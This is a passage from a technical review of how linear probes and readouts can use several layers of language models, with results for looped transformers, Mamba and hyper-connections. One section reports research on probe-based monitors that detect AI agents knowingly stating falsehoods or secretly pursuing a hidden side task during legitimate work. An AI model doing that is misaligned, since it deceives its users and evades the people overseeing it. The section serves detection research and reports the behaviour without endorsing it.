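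| Learned weighted sum of layers | 4,129 | Adding the layers doesn't cancel the signal |
| All layers joined end to end | 131,073 | A linear encoding in the layers taken together |
| Separate probes, scores averaged | 131,104 | A linear encoding at most of the layers |

The weighted sum is the oldest of the multi-layer designs. Peters and colleagues introduced it with ELMo in 2018, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick used it on BERT in 2019 to work out at what depth the model handles each step of language analysis. Training finds positive weights s that sum to 1, along with an ordinary probe on the result:

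w·(s₁h₁ + … + s_Lh_L) + b = s₁(w·h₁) + … + s_L(w·h_L) + b

The right-hand side shows that this design applies the same direction w at every layer and averages the scores. In the toy network, weighting layers 1 and 2 equally makes both entries the average of truth and language. A true English statement then becomes indistinguishable from a false French one, and the AUC drops from 1 to 0.875. Unequal weights avoid this cancellation, and a weight of 1 on one layer makes the design a single-layer probe. So the weighted sum can work when the format changes across layers, but it gets the full benefit of several layers only if those layers share a direction.

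Adding layers makes more sense in a transformer than in the toy network. The running sum carries whatever layer k writes into every later term. If f_k is that layer's output, then

s₁h₁ + … + s_Lh_L = h₁ + S₁f₁ + … + S_{L−1}f_{L−1}

where S_k is the total weight of the layers after k. These totals can only shrink with depth, so the mixture is the final activation with the late additions faded. That could bring back a property that the last layers have written over.

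On 191 tests that used the CLS token, Batra and colleagues' learned mixture of layers averaged 0.683, below both the last layer alone (0.692) and the best layer (0.715). The mixture could have matched the last layer by giving it all the weight, so its lower score must come from the fitting, not from missing information.

Concatenating the layers, or joining their activations end to end, gives each layer its own weights, so the layers don't need to share a direction. The danger is overfitting. Unless the examples are arranged in some special way, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling, even a random one, of as many examples as it has parameters, and about half of all labellings of twice as many. For Llama-3.1-8B, a perfect training score is therefore uninformative below about 4,100 examples with one layer, or 131,000 with all 32. It becomes informative only well above 8,200 and 262,000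 examples, respectively.

Bakker and Louizos had far less data than that, only 490 training questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Their probes predicted the correct option in multiple-choice questions from activations just before the model answered. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes a probe usable with so few examples. The table shows AUCs on held-out questions, averaged over six models. The strong penalty is 100 times the weak one.

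| Questions | One layer (80% depth), weak penalty | All layers, weak penalty | All layers, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.952 |
| MMLU, four options | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.942 |

With the weak penalty, using all the layers instead of one lowered the score by 0.012 on the four-option TruthfulQA questions. With the strong penalty, the all-layer probe scored higher than the single-layer probe, but by at most 0.008, and a stronger penalty might have helped the single-layer probe as well. Concatenation is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a layer, but it doesn't seem to capture much more than a well-chosen single layer does.

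It is less reckless than the parameter count suggests, because the usual penalty (on the squared weights) forces the weight vector to be a weighted sum of the training activations. The score of a new input x is then

a₁(x₁·x) + … + a_n(x_n·x) + b

with one coefficient a for each training example, so 490 examples give 490 coefficients however many layers the vectors contain. When x joins several layers, each product x_i·x is the sum of the products at the separate layers. The probe compares layer 5 only with layer 5, and a change of format between layers does it no harm. Layers with longer activations do count for more, which is why one should standardise the entries first, as Bakker and Louizos did for these probes.

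### Describing an activation by its distance from examples

Bakker and Louizos's main proposal takes this comparison with examples a step further. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe each new input x by its angle to every anchor a_k:

r_k(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_k) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_k)‖) )

Here g joins the activations of all layers. With 300 anchors, the probe has 300 weights and a bias, whatever the model's width or depth.

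Rotating the activations of any layer leaves the angles unchanged, as long as the anchors rotate with them. The method therefore does not need common coordinates, but it still relies on common geometry, because the same inputs have to lie close together in both places. Bakker and Louizos join the layers here without rescaling them. Since activations tend to grow with depth, the late layers probably dominate the angles, which weakens the claim to use the whole network.

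Within one model, anchored probes did about as well as ordinary ones at 80% depth. They were better at predicting whether a half-finished solution to a mathematics problem would be correct (an AUC of 0.818 against 0.779) and slightly worse on the two safety datasets. Their main advantage is in transferring between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe from one can be applied to the other. On the multiple-choice tasks, ordinary probes transferred this way had an average AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.94 for anchored probes.

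They also did better on some new datasets. Ordinary single-layer probes trained on the two-option TruthfulQA questions had an AUC of 0.749 on SciQ, a set of science questions. Anchored probes reached 0.853 with one layer and 0.880 with all of them, so most of the improvement came from the anchors, not the extra layers. When probes trained on one of the two safety datasets were tested on the other, anchors made no difference on average.

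The method can also fail without warning. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes for mathematical correctness to GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC was only 0.524, although probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. Detecting the failure would have required labelled examples from GPT-OSS-20B.

### Combining scores from six depths

The last design in the table trains a separate probe at each layer and averages the scores. How much this helps depends on whether the probes make the same mistakes. If k probes separate the classes equally well, by d′, and their scores within each class have a correlation of ρ, the average separates them by

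d′ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

A probe with a d′ of 2 has an AUC of 0.92. Averaging six such probes raises the AUC to only 0.94 if the correlation between them is 0.8, but to 0.99 if it is 0.3. Neighbouring layers have nearly the same activations, so averaging probes from widely spaced layers should help more than averaging probes from adjacent ones.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used such a spacing to detect deception. They read six layers between 30% and 90% of the depth and trained on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant had knowingly stated a falsehood. The simplest of their four designs, averaging, leaves out any layer whose probe has a training loss above 0.6 (constant guessing gives 0.69). All six layers passed. The rule uses only training data, so it can't leak information from the test data.

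The hardest tests involved AI agents that pursued a hidden side task while doing legitimate work. After every step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two. The table shows results for Kimi K3, the largest model they tested, on one of these benchmarks, SHADE-Arena.

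| Probe | How it combines six layers | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Averages the scores of six linear probes | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | Averages the scores of six small neural networks | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| EFC | Joins the layers, then compresses them to 64 numbers | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | Compresses every layer with the same matrix, then applies attention across tokens and layers | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

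The axial probe's single matrix relies only weakly on the layers sharing a format. The probe keeps 256 numbers per layer, which is enough room for several different directions, and adds a label for each layer so that later steps can treat the layers differently.

All four designs read the same six layers, so the lead of the last two is not evidence for using more layers. EFC and the axial probe also read every token of the final exchange, while the ensembles read only one. On the other larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 of one another. Kimi K3 may be a special case because its Attention Residuals could make a separate probe at each layer less reliable, but nobody has tested that explanation.

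Such designs can compete with monitors that use much more compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that judged the agent's actions from the text alone. For a first detector, though, a linear probe on one well-chosen layer is the sensible baseline. The wording of the question can matter more than the probe's design. On the smallest model, rewording the question changed a probe's AUC by up to 0.33.

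### Choosing on the wrong data

The most common mistake is to score every layer on the test set and report the best. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%. With 200 test examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would appear almost six points better than it is. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, which reduces this bias, but trying eight points inside every layer raises the number of candidates to 256. Researchers should choose the layer, point and penalty using validation data and keep the test set for one final measurement.

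In Bakker and Louizos's layer sweeps, the single-layer probe with the best test score often scored higher than their all-layer anchored probe, but a single-layer probe chosen on validation data didn't do so consistently. The probe chosen on validation data tied with the all-layer probe on BeaverTails and scored lower on Toxic-chat, at 0.820 against 0.836.

The metric used to choose layers should also match how the probe will be used. A monitor that reads every conversation must raise few false alarms, but AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that raise many. When Bakker and Louizos moved anchored probes to another model on BeaverTails, the AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, while the share of unsafe answers caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell much further, from 82% to 64%.

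Even a properly validated layer can be the wrong choice for new data. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on versions with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. The best layer came earlier as the damage got worse, so a layer chosen on clean images would have been too deep for the damaged ones. In language models, the chosen layer can instead be too early, as with the early-layer truth probes that failed on negated statements.

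It is safer to validate on at least one dataset that differs from the training data in the way real use will. If several adjacent layers then score about equally well, one in the middle of that range is a better choice than the top scorer, because the property will still be readable there if the range shifts slightly.

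## Networks trained or built so that one readout fits more of their depth

The methods so far fit a readout to an existing network. Researchers can also train a network so that one readout fits many of its layers, usually to speed up inference. With early exit, a model stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction there is confident enough, which saves computation on easy inputs.

Ordinary language models are poorly suited to using one readout across layers. *AdaDecode* (2025) applied the final output head of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to layers 8, 16 and 24, where it mostly gave low probabilities to the tokens the model went on to write. Separate heads trained for each of these layers, with the model's own weights frozen, made many confident predictions. The layers therefore contained the upcoming token, or at least strong hints of it, in a format the final head couldn't use.

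### One classifier at every layer

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, changed the layers instead of adding heads. Their method, aligned training, applies one classifier W to all L layers and minimises

λ_1·CE(Wh_1, y) + … + λ_L·CE(Wh_L, y), with λ_ℓ = 2ℓ/(L(L + 1))

where y is the correct answer and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives that answer a high probability. This is a fixed readout that the network learns to suit. The weights λ favour deep layers. In a 12-layer network, the last six layers carry 73% of the total weight and the first layer 1.3%.

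Jiang and colleagues used aligned training to train vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and to fine-tune BERT on six text classification tasks and GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. On CIFAR-10, they applied the last-layer classifier to each layer of a 12-layer network. Training accuracy kept rising up to the last layer in an ordinary network, but levelled off at about layer 7 with aligned training. Aligned training also made BERT more accurate than an ordinary one at every layer, and GPT-2's intermediate layers better at predicting the next token.

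The shared classifier was about as accurate at each layer as separate classifiers. It also saves a lot of memory in language models, where every classifier has a row for each token in the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 with an exit at every layer would have 542 million parameters with separate classifiers and 117 million with a shared one.

Accuracy on ImageNet was lower with early exit. An ordinary network reached 80.28%. The aligned network reached 77.96% while running 1.36 times as fast, and a network with separate classifiers reached 78.32% while running 1.42 times as fast. These figures combine the effects of aligning the layers and stopping early, so they don't show how much accuracy the alignment alone loses.

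Rewarding similar activations directly worked less well. When Jiang and colleagues added a loss term for the cosine similarity between each layer and the last, the similarity and accuracy of the early layers improved only slightly. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) calls similarity necessary but not sufficient for early exit, and also compares the predicted probabilities and top tokens.

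A shared readout can make training easier. *One Model, Many Latencies* (2026) describes a network that removes noise from speech and can stop at several depths. One decoder shared by all the exits worked better than a separate decoder for each, and the researchers attribute this to the consistent representation that sharing enforces. Each exit was still a compromise, because its layer also had to provide input for the layers after it. The researchers therefore trained with the shared decoder first, then gave each exit its own copy and continued training.

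*SOLO* (2026) applies the idea to larger language models, including some with 1.3 billion parameters, by pretraining them in modules that share an output readout. From the first module on, the final readout chose the same top token as an ordinarily trained model about 60 to 75% of the time. In three other variants in the study, agreement stayed at about 10 to 25% until the last module. In one passage, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already got most of the words right at its six-layer exit. Deeper exits changed a handful of words, most often those that depend on something mentioned earlier.

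All of these methods align the layers only for predicting the network's output. The CIFAR-10 classifier has ten rows, so it uses at most ten directions in an activation of 384 numbers. The loss does not keep the other directions stable, so a probe for another property, such as whether a picture was taken at night, could still fail to transfer between layers.

### What it cost Oskin's language models

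Oskin applied similar pressure to the 12-layer language models whose concept directions turn by about 29° per layer. He trained them from scratch with an added penalty,

(α/L)·(D(p‖p_1) + … + D(p‖p_L))

where p is the model's final prediction, p_ℓ is the logit lens's prediction at layer ℓ, and D measures how far apart the two are. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. To measure the effect, he decoded each activation with the logit lens and took the angle between the resulting token scores and the final ones. An angle of 0° means that the scores point the same way, and 90° means that they are unrelated.

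The table shows the strongest version of this penalty and a milder one that depends only on the angle. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Training | Angle in the middle layers | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75° | 0.271 | 19 |
| Every layer must match the final prediction | 15° | 0.142 | 28 |
| Every layer's scores must point the same way | about 13° | 0.258 | 19.5 |

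Quality fell steadily as the first penalty grew stronger, so no setting brought the layers closer to the output without lowering quality. The second penalty seems to lower quality very little, given that ordinary models trained from different random seeds range from 0.254 to 0.271 on LAMBADA. However, only six of 15 training runs with this penalty produced a usable model, compared with five of nine ordinary runs.

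In the models that did work, the contributions of the MLPs and attention largely cancelled out. In an ordinary model, the MLPs add an average of 255 to the score of the predicted token, and attention adds almost nothing. With the angle penalty, the MLPs added 9,103 and attention subtracted 8,113, so a 1% change in attention's contribution would change their sum by about 8%. A probe on the residual stream reads only the sum, so it can't detect this cancellation.

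The activations also varied along fewer directions. Oskin measured this with the participation ratio,

(λ_1 + … + λ_d)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_d²)

where the λs are here the variances of the activations along their principal directions. If the activations vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. In the first half of the network it fell from about 25 to 14, while the benchmark scores stayed in the normal range. This is a warning for anyone who trains a model to be easier to read, because the model may lose room for other information without any drop in its scores. Oskin points out that this loss might matter in larger models or on other tasks, which he didn't test.

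### Why attention may need to stay off the output directions

In Oskin's explanation, attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors, called values, that it computes from that token and earlier ones. In "The cat sat on the", the model might predict "cat" after the first word and "sat" after the second. If the values carried these predictions in the output's format, averaging them would raise the scores of "cat" and "sat" after the last word, where the model should predict "mat". Values at right angles to the output directions can carry information between tokens without this interference.

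He tested the idea on five ordinary trained models by turning attention's values towards the output directions. This raised the loss 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size at 10°, and 84 times as much at 20°. At 40° the ratio was only 16, because a random turn of that size also does serious harm. When he repeated the turns without the averaging, so that each token kept its own turned value, the two kinds of turn did almost equal damage, with ratios of 1.05 at 10° and 1.14 at 20°.

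The control without averaging is good evidence that the damage comes from mixing tokens. It doesn't show that a model trained differently would be damaged in the same way, since Oskin applied these turns after training. The models with the angle penalty could adapt, and did so through the large cancelling contributions. The explanation also doesn't directly cover MLPs, which don't mix tokens but write at almost the same angle as attention in layers 1 to 7 (84.5° against 84.9°). Oskin suggests they write there because the content they work on is already there.

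### Why the two studies disagree

The GPT-2 model that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned is about as large as Oskin's models, so model size doesn't explain why a shared readout had a small downside for them and a large one for him.

The difference in task is a more likely reason. An image classifier gives one answer per image, usually read from a single CLS token. If attention averages the vectors of image patches that already point towards "dog", the result still points towards "dog". In a language model each token has a different answer, so averaging can mix them up. The output also takes up more of a language model's activation. Ten image classes leave most of the classifier's 384 dimensions free, whereas the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is far larger than the 768 dimensions of Oskin's models.

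The losses also differ in their targets and in how they weight the layers. Aligned training compares each layer with the correct answer and gives little weight to the early layers. Oskin's first penalty weights every layer equally and requires layer 1 to match a prediction that the model takes 12 layers to compute. This impossible requirement may have caused much of the damage, since the angle penalty brought the middle layers just as close to the output but harmed the scores much less.

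Even the GPT-2 results don't contradict Oskin's, because Jiang and colleagues report better predictions from the intermediate layers of a pretrained model, while Oskin reports worse predictions from the last layer of models trained from scratch. A direct test would be to train Oskin's models with the weights λ from aligned training and measure both the final predictions and the participation ratio.

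### Fixing the coordinates in advance

Two ordinary models trained from different seeds represented their concepts in directions about 90° apart, even after Oskin had aligned their output directions. Since the choice of coordinates seems arbitrary, he also tried to choose them himself for the early layers, without pulling those layers towards the output.

He drew a random set of axes before training and penalised correlations between the activation's coordinates along those axes in the first six layers. He also added a penalty that kept those layers at right angles to the output and pulled the last six layers towards the output, and he placed a fixed rotation between the two halves of the network. Seven of eight runs succeeded. Correlations were 3 to 28 times lower along the chosen axes than along others, LAMBADA accuracy was 0.265, and perplexity rose by only 0.4.

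Oskin expects such models to be directly comparable with one another in these layers. But keeping coordinates uncorrelated doesn't determine which coordinate holds which property, so two layers could satisfy the penalty and still hold the same properties in swapped coordinates, as in the toy network. In models with the fixed rotation, concept directions still turned by 28.7° per layer within the first half. A fixed probe would need a penalty that ties each property to a specific axis.

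### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times in one pass. If layer 5 of the block reads a truth value along w in the first loop, it will also read along w in later loops, because its weights are the same. This is a reason to expect the same format at the same position in each loop, but it gives no reason to expect layers 5 and 20 of the block to share a format, since their weights differ.

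*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs a block of 48 layers four times, and its training rewards a correct next-token prediction at the end of every loop. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a repeated core of four layers, and two closing layers. Wang and Reid ran the core 16 times. Huginn's training rewards only the prediction after the closing layers, and the model feeds the encoded input back into the core at every repetition.

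J-lenses, which use the average effect of one layer on a later one, were fitted to the looped model Ouro with the ends of individual loops as targets, as well as the end of the network. One test used a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The prompt doesn't contain the word "Italy", but Ouro represents the concept in the middle layers of loops 2 and 3. The map from the middle of a loop to the end of the same loop preserved "Italy". The map from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 lost it, even though the concept was present in both places.

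Distance alone doesn't explain the loss. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, a map across 39 layers preserved "Italy", even though it fit worse overall (a cosine of 0.19) than Ouro's map between loops (0.31 to 0.45). But the test used only one concept in one prompt, and it shows only that the average Jacobian fails. A map fitted directly to pairs of activations, such as a Procrustes rotation, might still connect the two loops.

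Representations at the ends of loops have a different format from those within them. At the end of loop 3, the plain logit lens's top token matched the final output's 92% of the time. One layer before the end of loop 4, it matched only 71% of the time, even though that layer is much deeper in the computation. A fixed readout therefore works best where training applied it. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its results into something close to a next-token prediction, from which the next loop builds intermediate concepts again.

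Their interventions support this. They replaced a concept in the middle of the model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. Editing loops 2, 3 and 4 worked in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for editing loop 2 alone. In the failed trials, the new answer rose after loop 2, but the original returned to first place by the end of loop 4.

Reused weights produced a repeating format, as predicted. Wang and Reid compared lens matrices from the same position in different loops, each with the end of its own loop as the target. In Ouro, their average cosine was 0.885, compared with 0.716 for lenses from different positions. In Huginn, the lenses for repetitions 8 and 12 had a cosine of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when the positions were offset by one repetition. A lens from one repetition can therefore be used for the others, as long as the distance to the target is the same.

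### How far a readout reaches in Huginn

Huginn's training doesn't reward predictions between repetitions, and concepts stay readable across them. But each lens works only for the one or two repetitions before its target. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at repetition 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at repetitions 2 and 3, one aimed at repetition 8 ranked it first at repetition 7, and one aimed at the end of the network ranked it first at repetitions 14 and 15. Someone using only the last lens would conclude that the model works out the answer near the end, although it had done so by the third repetition.

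The concept lasts because the model keeps recomputing it. When Wang and Reid withheld the input from repetition 8 onward, the answer's median rank immediately dropped from 11 to 2,749, then to around 40,000, close to chance. When they switched to a different prompt's input, even as late as repetition 12, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases.

The logit lens can also read Huginn slightly at every depth. Throughout the repetitions, its top token matched the token the model wrote next at 15 to 25% of positions. The match rate never exceeded 9% in Qwen's early and middle layers, and it was 1 to 7% in the middle of Ouro's loops. Huginn's training varies the number of repetitions at random, so the output head has to work at many depths. Wang and Reid think this has a similar effect to rewarding every loop in Ouro, but a weaker one.

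The best readout still depends on the layer's position within the core. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn 100 short arithmetic questions and read all four core layers, both with the logit lens and by passing activations through the model's two closing layers before decoding them. With the logit lens, the first three layers gave many digits and the fourth almost none. For one activation from the fourth layer, the logit lens's top tokens included "unity" and "friendships", while the closing layers produced five digits. At the first layer, however, the closing layers produced general words such as "answer", while the logit lens gave digits.

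Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output goes both to the next repetition and to the closing layers. They conclude that one has to judge a lens layer by layer. Wang and Reid, however, found that the logit lens gave the correct next token its highest probability at this layer. Wang and Reid used conversational prompts instead of arithmetic and measured probabilities instead of ranks, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

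Rewarding intermediate layers can produce some of the structure that looping does. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow a chain of links between 16 nodes and name the node reached after a given number of steps. They trained a separate linear probe at every layer for each node along the way. In a model that looped four layers eight times, the nodes became readable one after another. In an ordinary 32-layer model that solved the task, none of the nodes were readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became readable, along with the answer, between layers 26 and 30.

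Sesodia and colleagues also trained the ordinary model with a next-token loss at layers 8, 16 and 24, using the shared output head. Its intermediate nodes became readable in sequence, though in uneven steps. At a learning rate where none of five ordinary models had solved the task, two of five trained with the added loss did. Here a shared readout helped the model, unlike in Oskin's experiments, but the added loss was also much weaker, applying to three of 32 layers with a total weight of 0.3. The probes were trained separately for each layer, so the result doesn't show that the layers share a format.

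### Mamba: information outside the residual stream

State-space models such as Mamba raise a different problem. A transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens, whereas every Mamba layer carries a memory of fixed size, called the recurrent state, from one token to the next:

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t is the state, and y_t is the result, which the layer processes further and adds to the residual stream. The state can hold information that the residual stream doesn't currently contain, so a probe on the residual stream can miss it at every depth.

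In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted J-lenses to the residual stream and the recurrent state in four Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They tested how well the lenses found known intermediate concepts in six kinds of task. A score of 1 means some layer always ranked the concept first, and 0 means no layer ever ranked it in the top 100. The table gives the results for Mamba-2. The last column is a control that combines the residual stream with a state with shuffled coordinates.

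| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Residual stream and shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Correcting typos | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Multilingual | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Wang and Reid combined the two readings by mapping each into the final layer's coordinates, scaling both to the same length and adding them. A plain sum also beat the residual stream alone on at least five of the six tasks in each of the four models. On four tasks, the shuffled control also scored higher than the residual stream, so not all of the gain comes from reading the state correctly. For poetry, the real state does almost no better than the control. On the other tasks, it beats the control by enough to show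 that the state holds concepts the residual lens misses.

One prompt was a question about what borders the northern side of the state with the Space Needle. After the word "Needle", both lenses showed "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions. Over the words "its northern border", "Seattle" dropped out of the residual lens's top 100 at every layer, then returned at the last token. The state lens at layer 28 ranked it first throughout. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, by contrast, "May" appeared late in the residual stream but never reached the state lens's top 100.

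A probe on only one of the two places can therefore miss something the model represents. This also applies to hybrids such as Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention. Wang and Reid note that their combined reading leaves out what Nemotron's attention layers store about earlier tokens.

### Hyper-connections: several residual streams

Hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, also force a choice of where to read. With n streams as the rows of a matrix X_ℓ, a layer computes

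X_{ℓ+1} = R_ℓX_ℓ + w_ℓᵀf_ℓ(r_ℓX_ℓ)

The matrix R_ℓ mixes the streams, r_ℓ sets how much of each stream the layer reads, and w_ℓ sets how much of the layer's output goes back to each stream. R_ℓ therefore affects how well a probe on one stream works.

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that small language models with four streams mixed them little after the first layers, where the mixing matrix R_ℓ was close to the identity. When they allowed mixing only at every sixth step, perplexity on the type of text used for training went from 26.22 to 25.93 in a medium-sized model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in a larger one. On another text collection, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15, so the remaining mixing may matter for unfamiliar text.

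With so little mixing, each stream behaves much like an ordinary running sum. One stream also supplied most of what each layer read, received most of what each layer wrote, and grew longer than the others. Alimaskina and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the four streams at every second layer and assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. From layer 4 on, most features belonged to this dominant stream, but in the earliest layers most belonged to a different one. A probe on the dominant stream could therefore work for much of the network but miss most of the features in the earliest layers.

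The convenience of reading a single stream may not last, because Alimaskina and colleagues regard the imbalance between streams as wasted capacity. All four streams start as identical copies, so they gave each copy its own learned scaling at the start. This made the streams more equal, and a single stream therefore less informative, while lowering the medium model's perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65.

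Other models with several streams don't clearly have a dominant one. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), which uses hyper-connections to fine-tune existing models, switched off one stream's connections at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. It found limited evidence of a dominant stream, and which stream mattered depended on the prompt. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams for different objectives, so the right stream to read may depend on the property being probed.

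Unless someone has measured where a property lies, the safest input for a probe is all the streams joined end to end. With four streams, the probe needs four times as many weights as it would for one, but it doesn't require the property to stay in one stream.
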